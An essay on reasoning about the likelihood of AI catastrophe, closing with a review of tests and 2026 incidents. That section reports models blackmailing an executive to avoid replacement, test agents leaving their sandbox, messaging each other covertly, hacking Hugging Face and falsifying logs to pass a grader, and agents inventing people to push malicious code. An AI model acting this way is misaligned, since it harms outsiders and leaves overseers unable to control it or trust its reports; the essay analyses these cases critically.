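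To apply the test of alternative causes, we ask whether the result could just as plausibly come about without the action. Some people argue for nanotechnology because it may give us a cheap way to make seawater drinkable, but nobody knows whether the solution will come from nanotechnology, biotechnology or something else. The argument that we need a superintelligence to stop a virus has the same weakness, since vaccines, better masks or much more limited AI might stop it too. The warning that a superintelligence might kill everyone does better, because a superintelligence cannot kill anyone unless somebody builds it, but a virus might still kill everyone if no superintelligence is built. To complete the test, we have to compare the two dangers, and knowing only that each is possible does not help us do that.

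Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls such symmetry arguments weak and preliminary, because more careful arguments will replace them. That seems fair. They are mainly useful for rejecting bad arguments quickly.

Hansson judges how serious a possibility is by asking whether the action is new, whether its effects are limited in space and time, and whether it disturbs a complex system whose balance we could not restore. He compares building a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark with releasing a new species of earthworm that would replace the ordinary one. Either might have some terrible unforeseen effect, but people have built many bridges, and a bridge, unlike a species of earthworm, does not spread.

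Some people had a similar fear that a powerful particle accelerator might create a kind of matter that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered by showing that the danger was not new, since particles with at least as much energy have always been hitting the Earth from space. Nobody can give the same reassurance about a superintelligence, which might also copy itself all over the world and have irreversible effects on governments and economies. The danger it would save us from is less new, since people have always lived with plagues, although an artificial virus could be worse than any natural one.

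Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, proposes evaluating a decision as if one of its possible futures had happened. We use the values we have now and the information available when we decided, so bad luck does not by itself make a decision wrong. If governments let a company build a superintelligence next year and it killed everyone, nobody would be left to look back, but we can already see that "no one had proved it was dangerous" would be a poor defence. Governments might instead ban it for ever, and a virus might then kill a billion people whom it would have saved. "It might have been dangerous" would also be a poor defence if they had never tried to find out whether it was.

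A delay seems easier to defend in both futures if researchers use it to test weaker systems and prepare for pandemics, because we can still build the machine next year if we don't build it this year. Someone who expects the virus soon, or who thinks less careful people will build the machine in the meantime, could reasonably disagree. The dispute would then be about how likely these events are, which is more useful than each side listing things that could happen.

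### Shown, ruled out or merely stated

The philosopher Betz sorts possibilities by what people have shown about them. He calls a possibility "verified" if someone has shown that it is consistent with everything we know, though it may still not happen. He calls it "falsified" if someone has shown that it is inconsistent with what we know. The remaining possibilities are those that people have stated without showing either.

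The possibility of Christiano's machine, which would predict everything by simulating the world atom by atom, including its own computer, has been falsified. That a machine can deceive people has been verified, because programs already bluff successfully at poker. The possibility that a superintelligence will kill everyone seems to have been merely stated. We know of nothing that rules it out, but we know so little about such machines that this is weak evidence that it could happen.

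It would be a mistake to ignore a possibility just because nobody has verified it. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, gives the example of a 2001 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its range for future sea levels came entirely from climate models, which left out the melting of the polar ice sheets. Nobody had verified or ruled out that the sea could rise further than the models predicted.

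Betz finds a related mistake in the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in Geneva. Some people feared that it would produce tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that no consistent theory allowed such black holes to survive and grow. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but he points out that a consistent theory nobody has thought of might allow this. The argument that particles already hit the Earth without destroying it is less open to this objection, because it does not require a complete list of theories.

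He also warns that the possibility of something happening doesn't show that we can bring it about. For example, the number of stars like the sun in our galaxy may be even, but no one can make it even. The environmental organisation WWF described a world that ran entirely on renewable energy by 2050 and called this goal achievable, although its scenario depended on many favourable conditions. Likewise, describing a perfectly safe superintelligence doesn't show that any company could build one.

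We can't infer how likely something is from the number of scenarios in which it happens. Betz criticises researchers who collected 162 scenarios of the world's energy supply and inferred from them that some renewable sources were more likely than others to play an important role. Those scenarios were not a random sample of possible futures. If nine out of ten published stories about superintelligence end in disaster, that may only reflect what people like to write about. The argument from counting possible goals has a similar problem.

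### What a proof of possibility is worth

We can use made-up numbers to work out how much a proof of possibility should change someone's mind. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain AI disaster is impossible, and a 4 per cent chance that it will happen if it is possible. Her overall estimate is half of 4 per cent, or 2 per cent. If somebody then proves that the disaster is possible, her estimate rises to 4 per cent.

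More generally, let q be her credence that the event is impossible, meaning how confident she is of this on a scale from 0 to 1, and let r be its chance if it is possible. Then:

total chance = (1 − q) × r

A sound proof of possibility reduces q to zero and so multiplies the total by 1/(1 − q), using the value of q before the proof. The table shows the effect when r is 4 per cent.

| Credence that the event is impossible (q) | Chance before the proof | Chance after the proof | Multiplied by |
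|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4% | 4% | 10 |
| 50% | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| 10% | 3.6% | 4% | 1.11 |
| 1% | 3.96% | 4% | 1.01 |

Such a proof should therefore matter a great deal to someone who was nearly sure the disaster could not happen, and hardly at all to someone who already thought it could. The proof cannot raise anyone's estimate above r, and it does not establish the value of r.

The proof must also establish the right kind of possibility. If Anna doubts whether anyone could ever build the machine, showing her that it is conceivable should not change her q, because conceivability is only the first step towards showing that something is probable.

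An observation can tell us more about risk than a mere possibility can. Suppose 1 per cent of AI systems of a certain kind are dangerous, and a test flags 60 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. A dangerous system is then six times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one. Out of 1,000 systems, 10 are dangerous, and the test flags 6 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 harmless systems. Of the 105 flagged systems, 6 are dangerous, so a flagged system has about a 5.7 per cent chance of being dangerous, up from 1 per cent before the test.

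If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, a second warning raises the chance that the system is dangerous to about 27 per cent. A warning from a third such test raises it to about 69 per cent. A second proof that something is possible, however, would add nothing to the first. Observations can also lower an estimate, since a system that passes the first test has only about a 0.4 per cent chance of being dangerous.

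### One long story or many short ones

Suppose a story about an AI disaster has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A sixth step of the same kind would reduce it to about 26 per cent, even if the added detail made the story more convincing, as it did in the experiments on forecasting.

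A disaster may be much more likely than any one story about how it would happen. Suppose there are twenty independent routes to it, each with a 1 per cent chance. The chance that none of them happens is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 per cent, so the chance of a disaster is about 18 per cent.

Hansson illustrates why independence matters with an accident that will happen if two safety valves both fail. Each valve has a 1 in 500 chance of failing during a year. If the failures were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 250,000. But one careless mechanic may look after both valves, or one fire may destroy them. If half of all failures come from causes that disable both valves, the chance of an accident is at least 1 in 1,000, which is 250 times as high.

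If the twenty routes shared a first step, their total probability would be lower. It would fall to 1 per cent if that step had only a 1 per cent chance. Before we add up the dangers in a collection of AI stories or multiply the failure rates of several safeguards, we need to know what the stories or safeguards have in common.

Hansson thinks engineers should still work through chains of events like these, because it helps them find weak points. But they can never be sure they have thought of every chain, so he does not trust the method to measure the total danger.

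### An estimate is no safer than its argument

In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that people who calculate a tiny risk often forget that the calculation may be wrong. Let X be the disaster, and let A be the claim that the argument behind the calculation is sound. The chance of the disaster is then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report normally gives only the chance of a disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. Multiplying these last two figures gives one in a million, so the real danger is about a thousand times as great as the report suggests. To believe the figure of one in a billion, we would have to be extremely sure that the argument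 contained no serious mistake.

Such mistakes do happen. An influential 1975 report on nuclear safety predicted damage to a reactor core once in every 20,000 reactor years (a reactor year is one reactor operating for one year). *Evaluating the Uncertainties* (Hansson 2016) reports that there have since been ten such accidents in about 15,000 reactor years, or one in every 1,500. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 1975 report studied American reactors and the accidents include Chernobyl, which had a different design. But anyone who applied the report's figure to all reactors would have expected about one accident instead of ten.

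The same reasoning applies to estimates about AI. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent sure that Belrose and Pope's argument is right, which puts the chance of scheming at 0.1 per cent or less, and would otherwise accept Carlsmith's figure of about 25 per cent. Her estimate should be 0.9 × 0.1 per cent plus 0.1 × 25 per cent, or about 2.6 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the 10 per cent chance that the argument is wrong.

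Pessimists have to make the same correction. If someone is 90 per cent sure of an argument that gives disaster a 95 per cent chance, and would put the chance at 1 per cent if the argument were wrong, their estimate should be about 86 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares would need to be very sure of their argument to be almost certain of its conclusion.

The formula also helps with a dispute about climate change. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, imagines that a climate model gives an 18 per cent chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet will begin to collapse by 2050, but scientists are not sure the model is right. J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson had argued that more doubt about a model should often make us more careful. Hopster replies that for a fixed outcome that is the worst that could realistically happen, we should multiply its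 probability by the probability that the model is reliable. If we are 50 per cent sure of the model, the 18 per cent chance becomes 9 per cent.

This seems to leave out the chance that the ice sheet will collapse even if the model is wrong. If that chance is 30 per cent, the total risk is 24 per cent, and doubting the model has raised our estimate of the danger. If it is only 2 per cent, the total is 10 per cent, and doubting the model has lowered our estimate. Whether Carter and Peterson are right in a particular case depends on what we should expect if the model fails.

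### Pascal's mugging

If even a very small chance of an enormous harm deserves attention, it may seem that we must give in to anyone who can describe a large enough harm or benefit. Yudkowsky called this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises Pascal a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal does not believe him, but if he allows even one chance in ten quadrillion that the mugger will keep the promise, his expected gain is 100 happy days, which is worth more than the money in his wallet.

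The simplest answer is to ignore very small probabilities. Hopster defends a version of this for the precautionary principle, the rule that we should guard against serious harm without waiting for scientific certainty. He argues that the size of a harm should matter only once the danger reaches some minimum level of plausibility. Above that level, we should ask for less evidence when the harm would be greater. There is no credible scientific basis for the fear that 5G phone networks will cause terrible illnesses, so Hopster thinks the seriousness of those illnesses gives us no reason to act.

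It is hard to say how small a chance should be before we ignore it. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring chances below one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day. But suppose a country has 1,000 factories, each with a one in 100,000 chance of exploding this year. If every owner ignores the danger, the country runs about a 1 per cent chance of at least one explosion. So whether a danger falls below the limit may depend on whether we look at one factory or at all of them.

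Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a deeper problem. Suppose you can save some lives for certain, and someone offers you a 99 per cent chance of saving a million times as many. That looks like a good exchange. A second offer again multiplies the number of lives by a million and cuts the probability by a hundredth. If you accept 3,000 such offers, the chance of saving anyone falls below one in ten trillion, and you are in Pascal's position. But if you refuse one of the offers, you have to explain why saving a million times as many lives did not make up for a slightly smaller chance. Some philosophers conclude that we should act on even tiny probabilities when enough is at stake.

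Pascal has a simpler reason to refuse. He has no better reason to expect a reward for giving up his wallet than to expect some other magician to punish him for it, so the mugger's argument fails Hansson's test of alternative effects. Pascal can give this reply without ignoring small probabilities in general. If he had evidence for the reward and none for the punishment, he would have to reconsider.

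Critics sometimes call concern about AI catastrophe Pascal's mugging. The criticism is fair if someone admits that the chance is minute and relies entirely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, but not if they put the chance at several per cent, which, as Price pointed out, is far from tiny.

### How easily could it happen?

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard doubts that risk is a matter of probability at all. In a 2015 paper he described two bombs hidden in a populated area. One will explode only if certain numbers come up in the next national lottery, and the chance of that is one in 14 million. The other will explode only if three strange things happen: the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by a huge distance, a very poor football team beats Manchester United by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a complete sentence in Polish during her next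 speech. Pritchard stipulates that the chance of all three happening is also one in 14 million.

He judges the lottery bomb to be the greater risk. A few coloured balls would have to fall slightly differently for it to explode, whereas the world would have to change a great deal for the other bomb to explode. On his view, a risk is high if the bad event could easily happen, given how things actually are. This helps to explain why a near miss is alarming even when we know such accidents are rare.

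Pritchard's account runs into difficulty when the lottery gets bigger. If the bomb had one chance in a trillion trillion of exploding, the balls would still only have to fall a little differently to set it off. Yet it would be foolish to worry more about that bomb than about one with a one in ten chance of exploding after a series of odd events. And if the two bombs in Pritchard's story really are equally likely to explode, it's hard to see why a bomb squad with time to defuse only one should choose the lottery bomb. He may be right about what people mean when they call a situation risky, but a government deciding how much to spend still needs probabilities.

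His idea is more useful when nobody knows the probabilities. Suppose two AI systems have never caused harm. One is kept off the internet only by a setting that a tired employee might change by mistake. The other runs on a computer with no network connection, in a locked room. We can see that the first could more easily cause a disaster, without estimating the probability for either. A story that begins with one wrong setting deserves more attention than one that requires a dozen separate changes.

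### Whether anyone can put a number on it

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher and author of *Prophecy*, a book on prediction, doubts that forecasts of AI catastrophe are very informative. The Irish Times reports the figures she discusses and a claim an Anthropic researcher made in September 2026. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record at prediction.

| Who made the forecast | What AI would do | By when | Chance |
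|---|---|---|---|
| Nine expert forecasters, in 2023 | Kill most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% |
| Superforecasters and other experts | Kill at least 10% of people | 2100 | 2.1% |
| Superforecasters and other experts | Cause human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| A researcher at Anthropic | Kill everyone | 2030 | More than 10% |

Véliz writes that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless". She also thinks that people's desires affect their predictions, and that some forecasts may be partly marketing. She adds that panic over these forecasts increases the danger, because frightened people may give more power to anyone who promises safety. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether the forecasts are accurate.

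The forecasts differ partly because they answer different questions. Killing a tenth of humanity is easier than killing everyone, and there is more time for a disaster before 2200 than before 2100. But this cannot explain why one person gives extinction a higher chance by 2030 than others give it by 2100. The lowest figures came from superforecasters and don't represent all experts. AI specialists in the same study gave about 12 per cent for the lesser catastrophe and 3 per cent for extinction. The study took place in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so later forecasts may differ partly because of what people have learned since.

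Even AI researchers can give inconsistent estimates. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of them about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and the median answer was 5 per cent. Other researchers in the survey estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10 per cent, even though this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one.

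Betz thinks it is a fallacy to treat an expert's opinion as a probability unless we have reason to think the expert has the relevant experience. His example is a group of climate scientists who estimated the chance that a system of ocean currents would shut down, and whose answers were not consistent with each other. He argued in *What's the worst case?* (2010) that when we cannot reliably assign probabilities to how a system such as the climate will behave, we should say only what is possible. Hansson similarly complains that risk analysts behave as if they were at a roulette table, where anyone can calculate the odds, when they are more like explorers entering an unknown jungle.

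Hopster gives the best argument on the other side. If we can tell a real possibility from a fantasy, we must have some evidence for it, and we can express that evidence as a probability, even if only as a wide range. Véliz seems to accept this in practice. She thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which she could not say without some idea of how likely a catastrophe was.

However, a single number can hide how little evidence supports it. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) compares a statistician who has tossed a coin a hundred times and gives even odds on the next toss with a pundit who gives even odds on a match because he knows nothing about either team. One more toss should hardly change the statistician's estimate, but news that a team's best player is injured should change the pundit's a lot. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are more like the pundit's, so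 it would be better to give a range and say what would change it.

A wide range of estimates may still be enough for a decision. Suppose a programme of safety tests would cut the risk of AI killing everyone, about 8 billion people, by a tenth. If the risk is 0.38 per cent, the programme saves about 3 million lives on average. If it is 30.5 per cent, the programme saves about 244 million. A government that could otherwise use the money to save one million lives should pay for the tests on either estimate. If it could otherwise save 50 million, it would have to find out which estimate was closer to the truth.

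## What tests and incidents show about scenarios once called far-fetched

Observing existing systems is one way to narrow such a wide range of estimates. When Bostrom argued in 2012 that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to stop people from switching it off, no machine was capable of trying. Since then, researchers have staged situations in which AI systems could try to prevent shutdown, and some systems have broken rules in ways nobody had planned.

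### Blackmail at an invented company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025) describes a test of 16 language models from several companies. Each model played "Alex", an AI agent in charge of email at a fictional firm. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as an email account, and take many steps without asking anyone. In the main version, Alex's instructions were to serve American interests. The emails then showed that the firm was moving away from that goal and that an executive called Kyle was about to replace Alex with a system that shared the firm's new aims. They also showed that Kyle was having an extramarital affair.

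Nobody told the models to blackmail Kyle, but 12 of the 16 did in more than half of their 100 runs. In a second version, Alex had no assigned goal and the replacement had the same aims as Alex. The table gives the rates for some of the models.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goal | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
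| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, so the models were not simply using any secret they came across. Telling Claude Opus 4 directly not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent.

These results refute the claim that a model with ordinary safety training will never blackmail anyone, though a single run would have been enough. They don't show how often this would happen in a real office. Anthropic's researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail seemed the only option. Kyle's colleagues had already failed to change his mind, and nobody above him could be reached in time. The researchers also kept revising the prompts to make two of their own models more likely to misbehave, so the 96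 per cent rate partly reflects their skill at writing prompts.

We cannot learn from Anthropic's test what share of offices would ever present an agent with such a choice. An agent that chose blackmail 96 per cent of the time would blackmail someone in about one office in a million if one in a million presented the choice, and in nearly one in a hundred if one in a hundred did.

The tests without pressure, in which no blackmail occurred, have a similar limit. A model that blackmailed people in 3 per cent of ordinary office settings would have about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 runs without blackmailing anyone.

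### The chimpanzee objection

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared research of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. A chimpanzee called Washoe amazed people by signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

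Summerfield and colleagues accept that Anthropic's blackmail study shows models can behave harmfully, but they think it is weak evidence of how inclined models are to do so, because nobody knows how they would act in a less contrived situation. Anthropic agrees with much of this and adds that putting the executive's affair next to the plan to replace the model may have encouraged the models to use every detail in the story, as if each had been included for a reason.

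They also complain that many studies lack a proper comparison. This applies more to some other studies than to Anthropic's, which varied the threat and the goal separately. In a study of models playing chess, for example, the researchers defined hacking to include surprising moves, which may just have been bad ones.

Summerfield and colleagues also suggest that some results sound alarming only because of the story around them. A model instructed to recommend one dessert may waver if it then reads that another is better, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. This is a fair point about why models waver, but the seriousness of the wavering depends on the options, and recommending the wrong dessert does little harm.

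They also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to rob anyone. The comparison is a good reason not to draw conclusions about a model's character, but it is less reassuring when an agent has a working email account, because a threat it sends while playing a part still reaches a real person.

Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use, and ran this version of the scenario 500 times. The model blackmailed Kyle in 59 of the 107 runs (55 per cent) where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 21 of the 324 runs (6.5 per cent) where it wrote that it was in a test. We would expect the opposite if the model blackmailed him only when it recognised the situation as fiction. But Anthropic warns that what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what produces its behaviour.

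### An attack on a real company

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's August technical report, it ran the tests in an environment it had meant to isolate, and turned off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Agents still reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

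OpenAI let three outsiders from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examine the records for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

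The attack began with tasks that agents could not do. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed in the messages came from this unsolved group. Stuck agents looked for another way to pass, and within hours they had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated marker would check how they got their answers. Most of the agents that joined the attack seem to have hoped to learn how the marker worked. In fact it checked only the answers, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

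This resembles Christiano's story of the machine that fakes its camera footage. Some of the agents learned to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 per cent of the records they examined, though all the ones they noticed were small trials. The incident therefore verifies, in Betz's sense, that a system seeking a good score may falsify the evidence the score depends on. But the agents were trying to fool an automated marker, and in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' written reasoning did not mention deceiving people this way.

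Other behaviour did not match the familiar stories. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing to run an experiment that might help the others, rather than pursuing only their own scores. When one agent suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, another objected that this would mean manipulating a real person. The first agent dropped the idea, but the attack on Hugging Face still went ahead.

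OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It later built a test to measure how often a model breaks into computer systems during this kind of work, and reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That drop is a good reason not to treat the incident as a guide to ordinary use of ChatGPT.

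It seems less unusual within OpenAI's own research. According to the same report, agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and in June some of them took over an internal service. Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. When OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a program without seeing the original, the agent found a way to copy it, and the training process counted this as a success. OpenAI found that agents searched their surroundings for such shortcuts more often as training went on. This provides part of the explanation that the counting argument lacked, by identifying a way that training favours one kind of bad behaviour over good behaviour. It does not show that training produces long-term goals such as making paperclips.

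Wijk and colleagues had more records than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them. They also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, although The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should cover this.

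### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes another unplanned event from late July. In 122 runs, AISI gave agents running on seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In 10 runs, agents used the real internet to target real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

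Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent, but this is not the chance that an agent will do such things in ordinary use:

- AISI had deliberately allowed access to the internet.
- It had turned off the filters with which developers block dangerous hacking.
- In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules.
- Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people outside the test.

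The 8 per cent figure combines seven models with different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (about 3 per cent), and the other five models in none of their combined 44. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so the 10 runs are weaker evidence than 10 agents that each misbehaved without help would be.

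The test conditions do not fully explain why agents acted this way, since they did so in some runs even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI does not yet know whether the agents thought the people they contacted were real or part of the test.

The event answers part of the chimpanzee objection. In Anthropic's study, researchers had written the affair into the emails and left blackmail as the obvious move, whereas nobody at AISI had written a story that called for invented people. But the evidence comes from a hard test under unusual conditions, so it doesn't answer the objection that we don't know how common such behaviour is.

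### Machines that misread their instructions

Stories about a machine that grants wishes word for word, like a genie, and cannot tell what the person really wanted poorly describe current AI systems. In one such story, someone asks for paperclips, and the machine does not understand that they don't want the planet destroyed to make them. But if a manager asks a current language model how to make an office as quiet as possible, it will suggest carpets and closed doors, not getting rid of the staff.

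People disagree about whether anyone ever predicted a machine like the genie. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a machine that is given the goal of making people happy and puts electrodes in their brains. He wrote that the machine might well understand that its programmers had not meant this, but that its goal was to make people happy, not to do what they had meant. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky, had made the same point in the title of a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Both clearly expected a powerful machine to understand people.

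Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, offered a more careful criticism in 2023. He argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had treated it as very hard to give a machine any usable way of telling which outcomes people would consider good or bad, and that GPT-4 could do this about as well as most people. He did not accuse them of predicting that a superintelligence would fail to understand us. Yudkowsky and others replied that the hard part had always been making a machine act on its judgements about outcomes. Barnett seems right that getting a machine to make these judgements has turned out easier than many people expected. But his argument does not show that getting it to act on them is easy, and the incidents of July 2026 suggest that it isn't.

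Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls what AISI's agents did "genie behavior". If a genie is something that doesn't understand what people want, the name doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 of the agents' records from that attack and found that agents often wrote that their conduct was unintended. One wrote that it had permission to attack only the test's own target. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Fortune (2026) had reported in July, before the outside investigation, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task.

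Summerfield and colleagues warn against reading beliefs and intentions into text like this, and the agents may not have known anything the way a person does. But the text correctly distinguishes what the task allowed from what it did not, and the agents went ahead anyway. Clearer instructions would therefore not have been enough to stop them.

### From small incidents to human extinction

Nobody has seen an AI system turn a planet into paperclips or wipe out humanity. The fact that we haven't seen extinction is weak evidence of how likely it is, because nobody would be left to see it. The absence of smaller disasters is better evidence. As far as anyone knows, no AI system acting against its makers' wishes has yet killed thousands of people.

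Whether the incidents of 2026 should make extinction seem more likely depends partly on what a person already expected. Suppose Priya and Tom both think a catastrophe would take five steps: agents would have to break rules to reach a goal, work together without permission, gain far more power, escape every attempt to stop them, and pursue something that leads to everyone's death. Both give each of the last three steps a 20 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

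Before the incidents, Priya gave each of the first two steps a 50 per cent chance, and Tom gave each 90 per cent. Priya's estimate of catastrophe was therefore 0.2 per cent, and Tom's was about 0.65 per cent. If they now take the first two steps for granted, both should raise their estimates to 0.8 per cent, which quadruples Priya's but increases Tom's by less than a quarter. A third person who thinks that one of the later steps is impossible should not change her estimate.

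They might also reasonably change their minds about the later steps. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), and thought it might be the last one we get. Someone who agrees with her may expect more capable agents to do the same things with worse results. But a warning also gives people a chance to fix what went wrong. OpenAI shut down the research model and removed the service the agents had used to communicate, and AISI is restricting internet access in its tests and adding monitoring that can block an agent as it works.

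Relying on such repairs means assuming that people will recognise a warning and act on it. The record from July is mixed. A maintainer realised the identities were false, and AISI stopped its tests within about an hour of the alarm. At OpenAI, a security tool had raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an internal service to pass messages, but those on call advised that the test need not stop.
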